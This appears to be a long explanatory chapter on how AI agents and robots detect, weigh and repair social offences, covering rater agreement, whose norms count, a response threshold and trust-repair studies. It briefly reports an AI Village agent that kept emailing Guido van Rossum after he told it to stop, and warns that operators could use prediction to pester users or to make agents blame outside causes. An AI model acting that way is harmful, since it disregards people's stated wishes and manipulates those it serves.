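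For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is also zero when agreement is at chance level and can account for how far apart two answers are. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, used it on 400 rules of thumb for social and moral conduct. Fifty Americans had labelled each rule by estimating what share of people would agree with it, choosing from five ranges between "under 1%" and "over 90%". Alpha was −0.032, so they agreed no better than chance. If most of them thought most of the rules were widely shared, chance agreement would have been high, and alpha would exaggerate their disagreement. Even so, the result is a reason not to let one annotator decide what "everyone" thinks.

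### What training and discussion do to the figure

Suppose the two raters in the first example meet to discuss the 20 clips on which they disagreed. They settle 12, six as offences and six as fine, and still disagree on the other eight, with each rater calling a different four offences. Raw agreement rises to 0.92, chance agreement stays at 0.58, and kappa rises from 0.52 to 0.81.

The discussion may have corrected mistakes, such as one rater missing that the user had asked the robot to wait. But the more confident rater may also have worn the other down. The designer should publish the kappa from before the discussion, then have both raters label new clips without talking. If agreement stays high, the raters have learned to apply the same standard.

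Guidelines can similarly raise agreement in two ways. Xu and Jurgens report that unclear guidelines make annotators less consistent, so clearer ones remove some confusion. A rule such as "count it as an interruption if the robot speaks before the person has finished" also raises agreement because whoever wrote it has already judged whether the interruption was rude, so raters no longer have to. Finer scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels, so a team can also raise agreement by offering fewer answers, even if no rater's opinion changes.

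A high kappa shows agreement only among the people who labelled the data. If two raters labelled another thousand clips, the estimate of their agreement would be more precise, but it still wouldn't show whether other people agree with them. For example, the students who labelled the SHREC videos mostly agreed with each other, but people who saw only short segments often rejected their labels.

Similar raters can also share a bias. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023), 102 non-autistic students rated recordings of autistic and non-autistic people getting to know each other, and tended to rate the non-autistic speakers and their conversations most favourably. Yet according to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a research review, eye contact and listening signals such as "mm-hm" are associated with better rapport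 between non-autistic people but worse rapport between autistic people. A non-autistic panel might unanimously mark a robot down for looking away from an autistic user who was more comfortable that way.

Using several language models as raters would not solve this. The 11 models that Galarnyk and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, agreed with each other only slightly more than the human annotators did, with an alpha of 0.11 to 0.16. The models' answers were mostly closest to those of people under 40, and often to those of people with higher incomes.

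It is better to recruit raters from the groups the agent will affect and to calculate agreement both within and between groups. If kappa is 0.8 inside each group but 0.3 across them, the groups probably have different standards, and training the raters further would only hide the difference. Xu and Jurgens describe a real case in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.

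### Whose judgement counts

When the disagreement is genuine, the designer has to decide whose view to follow. The recipient has an obvious claim, because the conduct affected them and they may know things that nobody else does, such as that the father in a birthday reminder is dead. Apologising to someone who took no offence is pointless, and telling an offended person that most people wouldn't have minded is likely to make things worse. But people sometimes resent proper conduct. A driver may be furious when a car-park robot points out that he has taken a disabled space. If the designer always followed the recipient's view, the robot would have to stop doing something that other people rely on.

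Following the majority fits the idea of a norm as a shared expectation. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* defines the norm as the most common answer. The majority's view is also the easiest to predict, and the study by Strimling and colleagues showed that language models already predict it well.

An average rating can be a poor guide to what the person an agent is dealing with thinks. The averages in that study had a typical standard error of 0.32 and were based on about 40 ratings each, which implies that individual ratings typically lay about two points from the average on the ten-point scale. In the least disputed scenario nearly everyone gave the same answer, while in the most disputed one the typical distance was over three points. An agent that follows the majority will also always override people with unusual standards, however strongly they feel.

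A community's stated rules have the advantage that an agent can read them before it acts. They apply to everyone, and nobody has to guess how others feel. For example, the maintainers of an open-source project can say whether they accept code from agents, and a contributor who ignores that has clearly broken an expectation. But communities write down only a small part of what they expect, and often with humans in mind. Maintainers who invite contributions from anyone may not have imagined an agent that sends 500 in a night. The people who write the rules also may not represent the other members' views.

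The argument for letting the operator judge is that it is responsible for the agent. The operator can see how the agent treats thousands of people, can change that behaviour and may have to answer for it in court. However, the operator often benefits from the conduct it would be judging. A company that earns money when people return to its chatbot has a motive to call pestering "engagement". Even well-meaning operators can misjudge, as the AI Village staff did with the thank-you emails.

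Each party is best placed to answer a different question, so these claims conflict less than they seem to. Recipients know whether they were hurt. The majority's view and the stated rules are evidence of what a community expects. Operators can impose stricter limits than the community does, but their approval should not make an offence acceptable.

The recipient's wishes can also change what counts as an offence. If everyone in an office uses first names, an agent that calls a new employee "Margaret" breaks no shared expectation, even if she dislikes it. Once she has asked it to call her "Dr Hughes", calling her "Margaret" again is an offence by the majority's standards too, because most people think people should respect such requests.

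### Ways to build disagreement in

Suppose 70 of 100 raters think it is fine for a chatbot to address new users by their first names, and 30 find it rude. The simplest method is to keep the majority label, "fine". The chatbot would then offend about 300 of every 1,000 users, and a test against the majority labels would record no errors.

Some older methods go further and assume that every item has one true label, which they infer by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Xu and Jurgens trace this approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. It suits questions of fact, such as whether the robot spoke first, but it can be unfair on questions of manners, because an annotator who consistently holds a minority view looks like one who keeps making mistakes.

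Keeping the spread of labels preserves the 30%, so the designer can compare first names with an alternative. If only 5% of raters object to using no name, leaving it out is the safer opening. *InterSocialBench* (2026), a collection of judgements about companion robots in the home, supports this kind of choice by recording each respondent's preferred action from a set, along with their positive and negative judgements of the actions in that set. An agent could use such data to find an action that is few people's favourite but that hardly anyone rejects.

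Measuring how much people disagree takes many raters. With three per item, there is a 34% chance that all three would call first names "fine", which would hide the disagreement. Many datasets have about that few ratings per item. MannersDB+, a set of ratings of robots in simulated living rooms, has 444 annotators but only about three ratings per scene.

Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, used MannersDB+ to predict each person's own ratings. The annotators had judged how appropriate it would be for a robot to vacuum, carry drinks, start a conversation or do one of several other tasks in a given scene. StARS borrows a method from the systems that recommend films. It learns a list of numbers for each person, each scene and each action, and combines them roughly like this:

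predicted rating = overall average + person's leniency + scene's general rating + match between person, scene and action

The leniency term accounts for some people rating everything high or low. The match term accounts for particular tastes, such as objecting to a robot serving food near a dog. Because people with similar ratings get similar numbers, the system can estimate how someone would judge a scene they have never rated.

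When five models were given only the scene, their predictions correlated with individual ratings at about 0.3. Adding StARS raised the correlation to between 0.53 and 0.57. The typical error fell by only 11% to 14%, and even the best version explained only about a third of the variation in the ratings. Ozbey and colleagues compared each model with and without StARS as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from its simple leniency term. If most of it did, the system learned mainly how strict people are and less about what each of them objects to.

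The gain was much smaller on SocNav1, a set of ratings of how robots move around people, where the correlation rose from 0.90–0.92 to 0.92–0.94. People may agree more about movement than about household tasks. But SocNav1 has only 12 annotators, and a larger group might have disagreed more.

The test also favoured StARS by holding back a random fifth of the ratings, which usually left the system with around 17 other ratings by the same person. A household robot might collect that many in time, but an agent that emails a stranger has none.

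Results are weaker when a system has to infer a person's standards from what they have written. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, used a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Their model predicted individual commenters' verdicts on new conflicts. Its accuracy was 67.0% with no information about the commenter, 71.4% with the five earlier comments by that person most similar to the conflict, and 65.9% with all of their comments.

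About 70% of the verdicts were "not at fault", so a program that always gave that answer would have been right nearly as often as the best model. Macro F1 is a fairer comparison because it counts both verdicts equally. The best model scored 62.6 on it, compared with 56.0 without any comments and about 41 for the program. Statements about age, gender and identity raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. An agent that adjusts its manners to a user's apparent age or sex would therefore gain little and could easily give new offence.

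Prediction can also be misused. Henderson and colleagues warn that someone could use such models to present a conflict in a way that avoids opposition from a particular person. An agent that can predict how much pestering each user will tolerate could pester every user up to that limit. Henderson and colleagues also advise against using the models in place of people's own feedback.

Asking is usually more accurate than guessing, provided the question is concrete. "What should I call you?" is easy to answer, while both sides have to interpret the answer to "How formal should I be?" Because questions take people's time, the amount of disagreement among raters can help decide when to ask. If 98% of raters accept some conduct, asking everyone about it would annoy more people than it would spare. If raters split 60 to 40 and the conduct will recur every day, one question at the start is well worth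 asking. With a stranger, the agent may have no acceptable way to ask and no basis for a prediction, so it should choose the conduct that the fewest people would mind, which may be to send nothing.

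## Deciding whether to respond

An agent that has probably offended someone need not always respond. Suppose an office robot greets a new employee by the wrong name, and she smiles and walks on. If the robot follows her down the corridor to apologise, it makes a scene in front of her new colleagues over a slip she had almost forgotten. A response can also interrupt a person's work, or reveal something uncomfortable, such as that the robot has been watching their face for signs of annoyance. If the person wasn't offended, the response causes these problems without repairing anything. But an agent that never responds leaves real offences unrepaired, so the decision depends partly on how much harm that would do.

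### What people let pass

People often let each other's small offences go. For *To err is human but to persist is diabolical*, Stivers, Chalfoun and Rossi (2024) collected 103 moments from recorded conversations in American English and Italian when somebody's response broke an expectation, for example by ignoring a question, talking over someone or turning down an offer. They checked whether the other person reproached the offender. They counted nudges such as "Your turn" and rebukes such as "Stop talking" as reproaches, but not silence or laughter.

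When offenders explained themselves at the time, others reproached them in 7 of 34 cases (21%), compared with 55 of 69 (80%) when they didn't. The odds of a reproach were about 16 times higher without an explanation, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 65. The researchers deliberately looked for reproaches, so both percentages are probably higher than in everyday life. The odds ratio is less affected, because adding reproached cases, both with and without explanations, can raise both percentages without changing the ratio.

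People reproached a violation more strongly when it was repeated. In one recording, Mike asks Joe the difference between two kinds of footstool, and Vic answers. Mike asks Joe again, since Vic may not have realised whom the question was for. When Vic answers a second time, Mike tells Vic that he didn't ask him. The evidence for this pattern is mainly close analysis of such examples.

Severity seemed to matter less. People reproached 75% of breaches of firm norms, such as answering a question, and 57% of breaches of weaker preferences, such as accepting an offer. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study included only 20 breaches of firm norms and could easily have missed a real difference. All the offences were small, so the result is little evidence of how people would respond to an agent that steals from or humiliates someone.

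The best explanations were specific and gave a reason outside the speaker's control. "I was writing a paper" worked, while "I don't want to" usually failed. This suggests that an agent can often deal with an offence most easily by explaining it while committing it. A robot that interrupts a conversation with "Your taxi is about to leave" may have nothing to repair afterwards. The explanation has to be true, or the agent will have deceived people as well as interrupted them.

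People may not reproach someone they haven't forgiven, because confronting someone takes effort and can damage a relationship. Stivers and colleagues cite field experiments in which few people confronted strangers who littered or played loud music on a train.

### What offences by robots cost

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo in which 60 people each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The person and the robot took turns to find objects, and participants believed they would earn $2 for each object they found. For half of the participants, the robot broke a norm in each of its last four turns. It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile", used up half the participant's next turn, made a loud noise in a laboratory where participants had been asked to keep quiet, and finally took a cup from the participant's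 tray. For the other half, it kept to the rules. The table gives the average ratings after the game.

| Rating (possible range) | Robot kept to the norms | Robot broke the norms | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.5 lower |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.8 higher |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.5 lower |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.3 lower, not significant |
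| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | none |

The evidence is strongest for the increase in discomfort (p = 0.0025). The losses of trust and enjoyment were only just significant (p = 0.046 and 0.042) and would not remain so after a strict correction for the number of scales tested. The loss of trust at Waterloo is probably real, though, because *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* also found that participants had less trust in a robot that broke norms than in one that followed them.

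The size of the drop in enjoyment is harder to interpret, because the offences also changed who won. Participants usually beat the well-behaved robot, but the robot that cheated often won by one object. Some of the drop may therefore have come from losing the game and the money. A comparison with a robot that won fairly would have separated the effect of losing from the effect of the offences.

The researchers also recorded physical signs of arousal, but had usable data from only 25 people. Those who met the norm-breaking robot had more frequent brief rises in skin conductance, which sweating causes, during all four offences than while reading. The other group showed no such increase during the same turns. Heart-rate measurements also suggested arousal, but did not differ significantly from those taken during reading. The arousal did not necessarily mean that people were offended. On video,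 people who met the norm-breaking robot showed more anger and surprise but also more amusement, and one participant found the way it knocked over the boxes funny.

Participants' ratings of severity rose with each offence, from the boxes to the theft. The offences came in the same order for everyone, so the theft may have seemed worst partly because it was the fourth, or the one they remembered best. The overrun and the theft, which left participants worse off, bothered them most, but the boxes and the theft changed their view of the robot most. Severity therefore has at least two parts, and an offence that hardly upsets someone can still lower their opinion of the agent.

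Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception of and Trust*, concluded from the same experiment that people expect robots to follow descriptive as well as injunctive norms. They counted the noise and the overrun as breaches of descriptive norms. But both also broke rules the participants had been given, so the experiment does not show that merely unusual conduct does damage.

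*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) compared different offences in the same game. At Yale, 80 people played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot, with 20 people in each of four groups. The first two times the robot lost in the middle ten rounds, it changed its hand gesture to win, swore, told the person that they "still suck at this game", or just stretched its hand, depending on the group.

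All three offences drew visible emotion from far more people than the stretching did. Swearing and insults more often caused amusement, while cheating more often caused anger, confusion or surprise. People who were cheated spoke 35% of all their words in the two rounds when the robot cheated, compared with 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching. Two rounds out of 30 are about 7% of the game, so people evidently talked no more than usual when the robot stretched. Afterwards, the people who were cheated rated their robot as less fair and less honest than the other three groups rated theirs.

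A strong reaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent should respond. An apology to someone who laughed at a swear word would probably spoil the joke, whereas someone who was cheated may want the round replayed. The amusement may not carry over to other settings, though, because an insult about one's work is much harder to laugh off than an insult after winning a round of rock-paper-scissors.

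In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied offences closer to everyday awkwardness. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with the humanoid robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact for half of the men, and said the same things without moving for the rest. In each of three rounds, the men chatted with Pepper, chose an item to take to a desert island and ranked five paintings, and Pepper tried to change their minds. In the third round, it interrupted them, made irrelevant remarks, asked them to repeat themselves and gave illogical reasons for its advice.

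Trust in both versions of the robot fell sharply, and their influence on people's choices fell by more than half. The expressive robot's errors, but not the still robot's, also increased activity in brain regions that people use to reason about others' intentions. Participants with more oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, tended to trust the expressive robot less. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that the hormone was a sign of vigilance. They also suggest that gestures and eye contact lead people to treat a robot's error as a social violation instead of a malfunction, which would leave an expressive robot with more to repair.

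Part of the lost influence was sensible, since people should pay less attention to a robot that gives illogical advice. An apology that restored its influence without improving the advice would leave them worse off. The main comparison also put the errors last, after participants had spent a long time with the robot. A further check that varied the order gave only weak support for the hormone pattern. Trust can also change during an experiment for reasons other than errors. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block without errors and rose after one with a failure.

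### Why people liked a faulty robot more

Errors do not always make people think less of a robot. In *To Err is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had 45 people, mostly students, answer a small humanoid robot's questions and then build things from LEGO on its instructions. With 21 of them, the robot made eight errors in about 12 minutes. Four were norm violations, such as interrupting the person or telling them to throw blocks on the floor, and four were technical failures, such as repeating a word over and over. The robot made no errors with the other 24.

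People rated the faulty robot 4.30 out of 5 for likeability on average, compared with 3.93 for the faultless one, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (p = 0.044). They did not rate the faulty robot as less intelligent. Mirnig and colleagues explain this by the pratfall effect, a finding from the 1960s that competent people become more attractive when they blunder. But each person in the error group experienced both norm violations and technical failures, and rated the robot only once, at the end. The norm violations may have added nothing to its likeability, or even reduced it while the technical failures raised it by more.

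This finding conflicts less with the Waterloo result than it seems to, because the two studies measured different things. The offences in the Waterloo study did not affect ratings of warmth, its closest measure to likeability. People can find a robot endearing and still not rely on it. In another experiment that Mirnig and colleagues describe, people who competed against a faulty robot in memory and reasoning tasks found it less competent and reliable but enjoyed the interaction more.

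The kind of error probably matters too. A robot that repeats "yellow, yellow, yellow" looks clumsy, while one that laughs as it takes an opponent's cup seems to do so deliberately. An earlier rock-paper-scissors study suggests that apparent intent affects people's judgement. The outcome was the same whether the robot falsely announced that it had won or changed its gesture, but people took the false announcement for a malfunction and the changed gesture for deliberate cheating.

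The stakes for participants also differed between settings. Nobody's reward depended on the LEGO tasks, so an interruption lost participants only a few seconds. In the memory and reasoning contest, the robot's mistakes presumably helped its human opponent. At Waterloo, the robot's offences took up participants' time and, as far as they knew, lost them money.

Finally, people expect more of an adviser than of a novelty. Most people in the LEGO study had never interacted with a robot before, and their patience might have worn off within a month. Pepper was supposed to give useful advice, and had already done so twice. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes a robot that chatted with people to build rapport and then made errors in a task. These people trusted it less than those who had skipped the chat did, perhaps because the conversation had raised their expectations.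 Politeness may not help much. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* used robots that did not look human, and people trusted them least when they behaved incorrectly.

No experiment has varied the error, the setting and the role one at a time, so these explanations remain tentative. For now, a designer can expect an offence to do more damage if it takes something from the recipient or looks deliberate.

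### A rule for the decision

Let p be the probability that the agent has given offence, B the benefit of repairing a real offence, and C the cost of a needless response. On average, a response gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C, so the agent should respond when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a chatbot may have hurt a grieving person with a joke. A short "Sorry, that was out of place" could help a lot if the joke hurt and does little harm if it didn't. With B = 3 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.25, so the chatbot should apologise if the probability that it caused offence is higher than that. Now suppose a robot may have annoyed one listener by rolling past during a lecture, and a spoken apology would disturb the whole room. With B = 1 and C = 3, the threshold is 0.75.

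Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the designer doesn't need to estimate either value separately. They need to decide only how many needless responses would be acceptable for each real offence repaired. If three would be acceptable, the threshold is 0.25.

Most alerts from current detectors would not reach that threshold. After an alert from the hypothetical detector described earlier, p is 0.14, so a response is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than six times the harm.

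B, the expected benefit of responding to a violation, has to account for the chance that the response will fail or make things worse. When the AI Village agent emailed Guido van Rossum to apologise after he told it to "stop", p, the probability that it had violated a norm, was close to 1, but the apology was another unwanted email. If B is negative, no value of p justifies responding. The agent should have stopped writing to him and left any apology he wanted to a person.

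### What moves the threshold

A more severe offence usually makes repair more valuable. If B rises from 3 to 9 while C stays at 1, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.10. However, C may also rise, because an apology for something serious can worry a person who hadn't noticed anything. Someone who hears "I'm sorry I insulted you" will go back over the conversation to find the insult.

Repetition first affects p, the probability of an offence. Suppose a robot calls a colleague by a nickname twice and gets an alert each time. The imaginary detector catches 80% of offences and raises a false alarm in 10% of other moments, so each alert multiplies the odds of an offence by eight. If the odds start at 1 to 49, they rise to 8 to 49 after one alert and 64 to 49 after two, so p rises from 2% to 14% and then to 57%. The robot should now apologise if its threshold is 0.25 but not if it is 0.75. This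 assumes that the two alerts are independent. If the colleague always pulls a face that the detector misreads, the second alert adds almost no evidence.

Repeating a violation also increases B, because people judge persistent offenders more harshly and because ending a habit prevents later offences. But an agent can get into the habit of apologising needlessly. The fifth apology in an hour is more annoying than the first, so the agent should count its apologies and raise C after each one.

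The form of the response can make the biggest difference. The table uses made-up values to compare three options.

| Response | Benefit if the offence is real | Cost if it is not | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the conduct without comment | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Acknowledge it briefly | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Apologise at length | 5 | 4 | 0.44 |

A response that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but it may not be the best response. To find the best one, the agent should calculate p × B − (1 − p) × C for each response and choose the one with the highest result. With these values of B and C, it should do nothing below 0.09, stop without comment up to 0.31, acknowledge the offence briefly up to 0.60 and apologise at length above that. After the first alert about the nickname, p is 0.14, so the robot should just stop using it. Stopping does little harm if the colleague liked the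 nickname. If she hated it, she won't have to hear it again, although she gets no sign that the robot has understood.

Timing also affects how disruptive a response is. An apology during a phone call interrupts the call, but afterwards it may take only a moment. Waiting also gives the agent time to see whether the person objects. But if the offending behavior would otherwise continue, the agent should stop it immediately and apologize later.

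### Inputs that are hard to measure

All three quantities in the rule are uncertain. A classifier's confidence score may differ from the probability of an offence, and may be far too high where offences are rarer than in the training data. For an apology to one person, p should be the probability that this person objected, regardless of what most people would think.

The experiments on robots' offences do not measure B directly, because they measure the loss an offence causes and not how much of it a response would recover. If an offence lowers trust by two points and an apology restores half a point, the benefit is half a point. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* states that the Pepper researchers have yet to examine whether acknowledging an error or apologising can repair trust. Their experiment used one robot and only young male participants,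 so the size of the loss may also differ with other people and robots. B should also include what the recipient gains, because an operator that counts only returning customers could find it worthwhile to apologise for pestering people and carry on doing it.

C is probably the least studied of the three. In the live test by Stiber and colleagues, people liked being asked whether something was wrong even when nothing was, which suggests that a needless question can do little harm. But they were doing a short task with an unfamiliar robot. Someone who hears the same question every day at work may feel differently by the second month.

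A designer can work with ranges instead of exact values. If the benefit is between one and five times the harm, the threshold lies between 0.17 and 0.50. The agent can then respond above 0.50 and say nothing below 0.17. In between, it can change its behaviour without comment or wait for more evidence. For mild offences, the operator could have the agent respond in a random half of these borderline cases and later ask a sample of people from both groups how they felt. That would give a direct estimate of whether responding helps, but some people who deserved an apology would not get one.

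## Choosing a repair

An agent that has decided to respond to a possible offence needs something suitable to say or do. Researchers have methods for clearing up misunderstandings, methods for restoring trust after a failure, and a few schemes specifically for social offences. A constructed case shows how well these methods fit. A woman tells her phone company's chatbot that her father has died and asks how to cancel his contract. The chatbot replies, "Well, that's one way out of a two-year deal!" and then gives the correct instructions. She writes back, "What?"

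### Conversational repair

In 1977, the conversation analysts Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks classified conversational repairs by who signals the trouble and who fixes it:

| | Speaker fixes it | Listener fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker signals it | "See you Tuesday, I mean Thursday" | The speaker hunts for a name and the listener supplies it |
| Listener signals it | The listener asks "Tuesday?" and the speaker corrects it to Thursday | "You mean Thursday" |

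Speakers fix most of their own slips. When listeners notice a problem, they usually signal it and leave the correction to the speaker.

Chatbots mostly wait for the user to signal trouble, and then repeat the message, rephrase it or ask a question. Here, repeating the message would repeat the joke. A clear rewording, such as "I meant that your father's death gets him out of the contract", would be worse, because it would remove any doubt about what the joke meant. Asking "Which part was unclear?" would make her explain to a machine why the joke hurt. These repairs only make sense when the message was acceptable and the user misunderstood it, whereas she understood the joke and was hurt by it.

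Her "What?" can mean that she didn't understand or that she can't believe what she has just read. Bassetti, Blanzieri and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents* that people often lead up to disagreement with a pause, an "Eh?" or a request to repeat something, because open disagreement can offend. Before answering, the chatbot should therefore check whether its last message contained anything she might object to.

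Some offences do come from misunderstandings. If she had written "Dad's gone" and the chatbot had taken this to mean that he had switched to another company, explaining the mistake would be honest and might help a good deal. The chatbot would still need to apologise for the joke, because the explanation wouldn't undo the hurt.

Who signals the trouble also matters for offences. If the chatbot writes "I shouldn't have joked about that" before she replies, she doesn't have to complain. That is the easiest outcome for her, but it requires the chatbot to detect the offence itself.

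### Trust repair

Research on trust repair addresses a different problem, people relying less on a machine after it has failed. The studies mostly compare five strategies.

| Strategy | What the chatbot or company might do | Difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry. I shouldn't have joked about your father's death." | She may find the words empty |
| Explanation | "I treated your message as small talk." | It may sound like an excuse, or be untrue |
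| Denial | "I wasn't joking about your father." | She can still see the joke on her screen |
| Promise | "I won't joke about this again." | The chatbot may have no memory of the conversation tomorrow |
| Compensation | Take £10 off her own phone bill | It may seem to put a price on her grief |

On average, these strategies help very little. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each strategy with making no repair attempt. That comparison matters because trust can recover by itself once a robot works properly again. If trust falls from 6 points to 4 and climbs back to 5 after an apology, but would have reached 4.8 without one, the apology added only 0.2 points. Esterwood and Robert found a statistically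 significant effect, but Esterwood described it as "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

However, trust in a robot is different from hurt feelings. The woman may trust the chatbot's instructions as much as before and still be upset. There is also some evidence that apologies restore trust in a machine's communication more than trust in its competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated their trust after a robot succeeded, after it failed and after it apologised. After the apology, trust in its communication recovered strongly, but trust in its competence recovered only partly. Some of this recovery might have happened without an apology. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for repairing offences, because they often lie in how an agent communicates.

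The other strategies have more obvious risks. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair. Promises are risky because the robot may fail again. *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study of robots whose words and gestures did not match, found that participants trusted a robot less after it broke a promise than after it gave a general apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) mentions a similar result in which a broken promise did more damage than silence. For the bereavement joke, only the company can make a reliable promise, because it controls the chatbot's instructions.

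Compensation worked best in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let participants down, either morally or through poor performance, and then apologised, denied the failure, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation increased trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced discomfort. This differs somewhat from the meta-analysis, in which apologies and explanations worked best. One possible reason is that compensation suits losses that can be made good, such as a turn the robot took from someone, better than harms such as a joke about a death, which a bill credit doesn't undo.

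### Competence or integrity?

How well a strategy works also depends on what people think went wrong. In *AI Apology*, a review of research on apologies by AI systems, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) list ability, integrity and benevolence as the three grounds for trusting someone. Researchers usually contrast failures of competence, where a machine could not do what it should, with failures of integrity, where it seems to have acted on bad principles. According to *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), competence failures mainly damage trust in a robot's performance, while integrity failures do more damage to moral trust. After both kinds of failure, denial made participants more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

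A dropped box looks like incompetence to nearly everyone, but people can interpret the joke either way. The woman may conclude that the chatbot can't recognise a bereavement, or that the company gave it a jokey personality to please customers and didn't care whom it hurt. Remarks may also look more deliberate than accidents. Bassetti and colleagues observe that people treat talk as intentional even when a remark slips out, because it would insult speakers more to suggest that they can't control what they say than to assume they meant it. People have less reason to be tactful towards a machine, so it is uncertain whether they extend this habit to chatbots.

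The interpretation affects which explanations help. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants encountered a hazard with a human or robotic partner. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, participants' views of its ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered. When it said it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, only their view of its ability recovered. The experiment found no difference between human and robotic partners. For the joke, "I didn't register that your father had died" should work better than "I try to keep conversations light". But the second explanation may be the true one if the company instructed the chatbot to be playful.

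Studies also disagree about whether a machine should accept the blame. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot ignored a person's directions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside causes and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which explanations that accepted responsibility preserved trust better than those that shifted the blame. It also cites a finding that may explain the disagreement, in which humanlike agents did better when they blamed themselves and machinelike agents did better when they blamed their surroundings. A chatbot that makes jokes probably counts as humanlike. An operator that chose explanations only for their effect on trust could end up with an agent that blames outside causes whether or not they were responsible.

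In *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020) classify a robot's failures without guessing at motives. They ask whether the robot did what its designers intended and whether, in hindsight, it should have done so. If the designers intended the chatbot to joke and it should not have, this is a design failure, and the remedies are an explanation, an apology and a better design. If the chatbot did what they intended and was right to do so, but the user expected something else, this is an expectation failure, and the remedies also include training the user. A designer who thought the joke was harmless could therefore classify it as an expectation failure and conclude that the bereaved woman needs training.

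The scheme suits faults better than offences because it defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on a robot to carry out its duties. By that definition, a joke that hurts a user but leaves her willing to use the chatbot does no damage to trust.

### Schemes made for social offences

The sociologist Erving Goffman described apologies as part of a longer exchange. The offender offers a remedy, such as an apology or an explanation, and the offended person accepts it. The offender then shows appreciation, and the offended person plays the matter down with something like "Don't worry about it". Goffman also thought that people who apologise split themselves into a part that did wrong and a part that sides with the rule.

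"I shouldn't have joked about your father's death" shows that the chatbot supports the rule it broke. But if the grieving woman accepts the apology in the usual way, she ends up reassuring a chatbot. It can spare her this by apologizing and then moving straight on to the cancellation.

Bassetti and colleagues built on Goffman's work to draw up a table of 12 kinds of disruption, using a robot bartender as their example. Five disrupt the task, such as a customer leaving without paying. The other seven disrupt social relations, such as pushing between two people who are talking or droning on while others wait. For each kind, Bassetti and colleagues describe whether people are likely to see it as intentional, whether it needs a recovery and what people usually do. For example, someone who pushes between two people apologises, and ideally the others play it down.

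The entry closest to the joke covers sensitive topics that people normally avoid in conversation, such as somebody's salary. People usually recover by carrying on as if nothing had happened, joking about it kindly or criticising the speaker. These are mostly responses for listeners, so they offer little to a chatbot that has caused the offence.

The entry could even cause the offence. The death of a parent is a sensitive topic to raise with a phone company, so an agent that followed the table literally could classify the woman's own message as the disruption. It might then ignore the death or make a kindly joke about it. The table also needs to distinguish topics that nobody should have raised from topics that call for sympathy.

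Bassetti and colleagues also sketch how the software might work. One module detects a disruption, another matches it to a recovery suited to the local culture, and a third carries out the recovery. A more advanced version plans ahead to avoid causing further problems. For example, if a stranger asks an awkward personal question, the agent changes the subject to the weather rather than politics. They presented this design as a proposal, not yet built or tested.

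Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RENOVI*, provide data for training and testing such systems. (The name is also written ReNoVi.) Their collection contains 9,258 conversations set in Chinese culture, of which people wrote 512 and ChatGPT generated 8,746. The human writers had to pass an exam on the task, and they then built each conversation around a given place, relationship, topic and set of norms. The collection supports four tasks:

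1. Detection: decide which norm applies to a line and whether the line breaks it.
2. Impact: decide whether the violation is likely to have serious consequences, such as bad feeling or damage to the relationship.
3. Remediation: rewrite the line so that it follows the norm, or advise the speaker how to follow it.
4. Justification: explain what was wrong and why the remedy helps.

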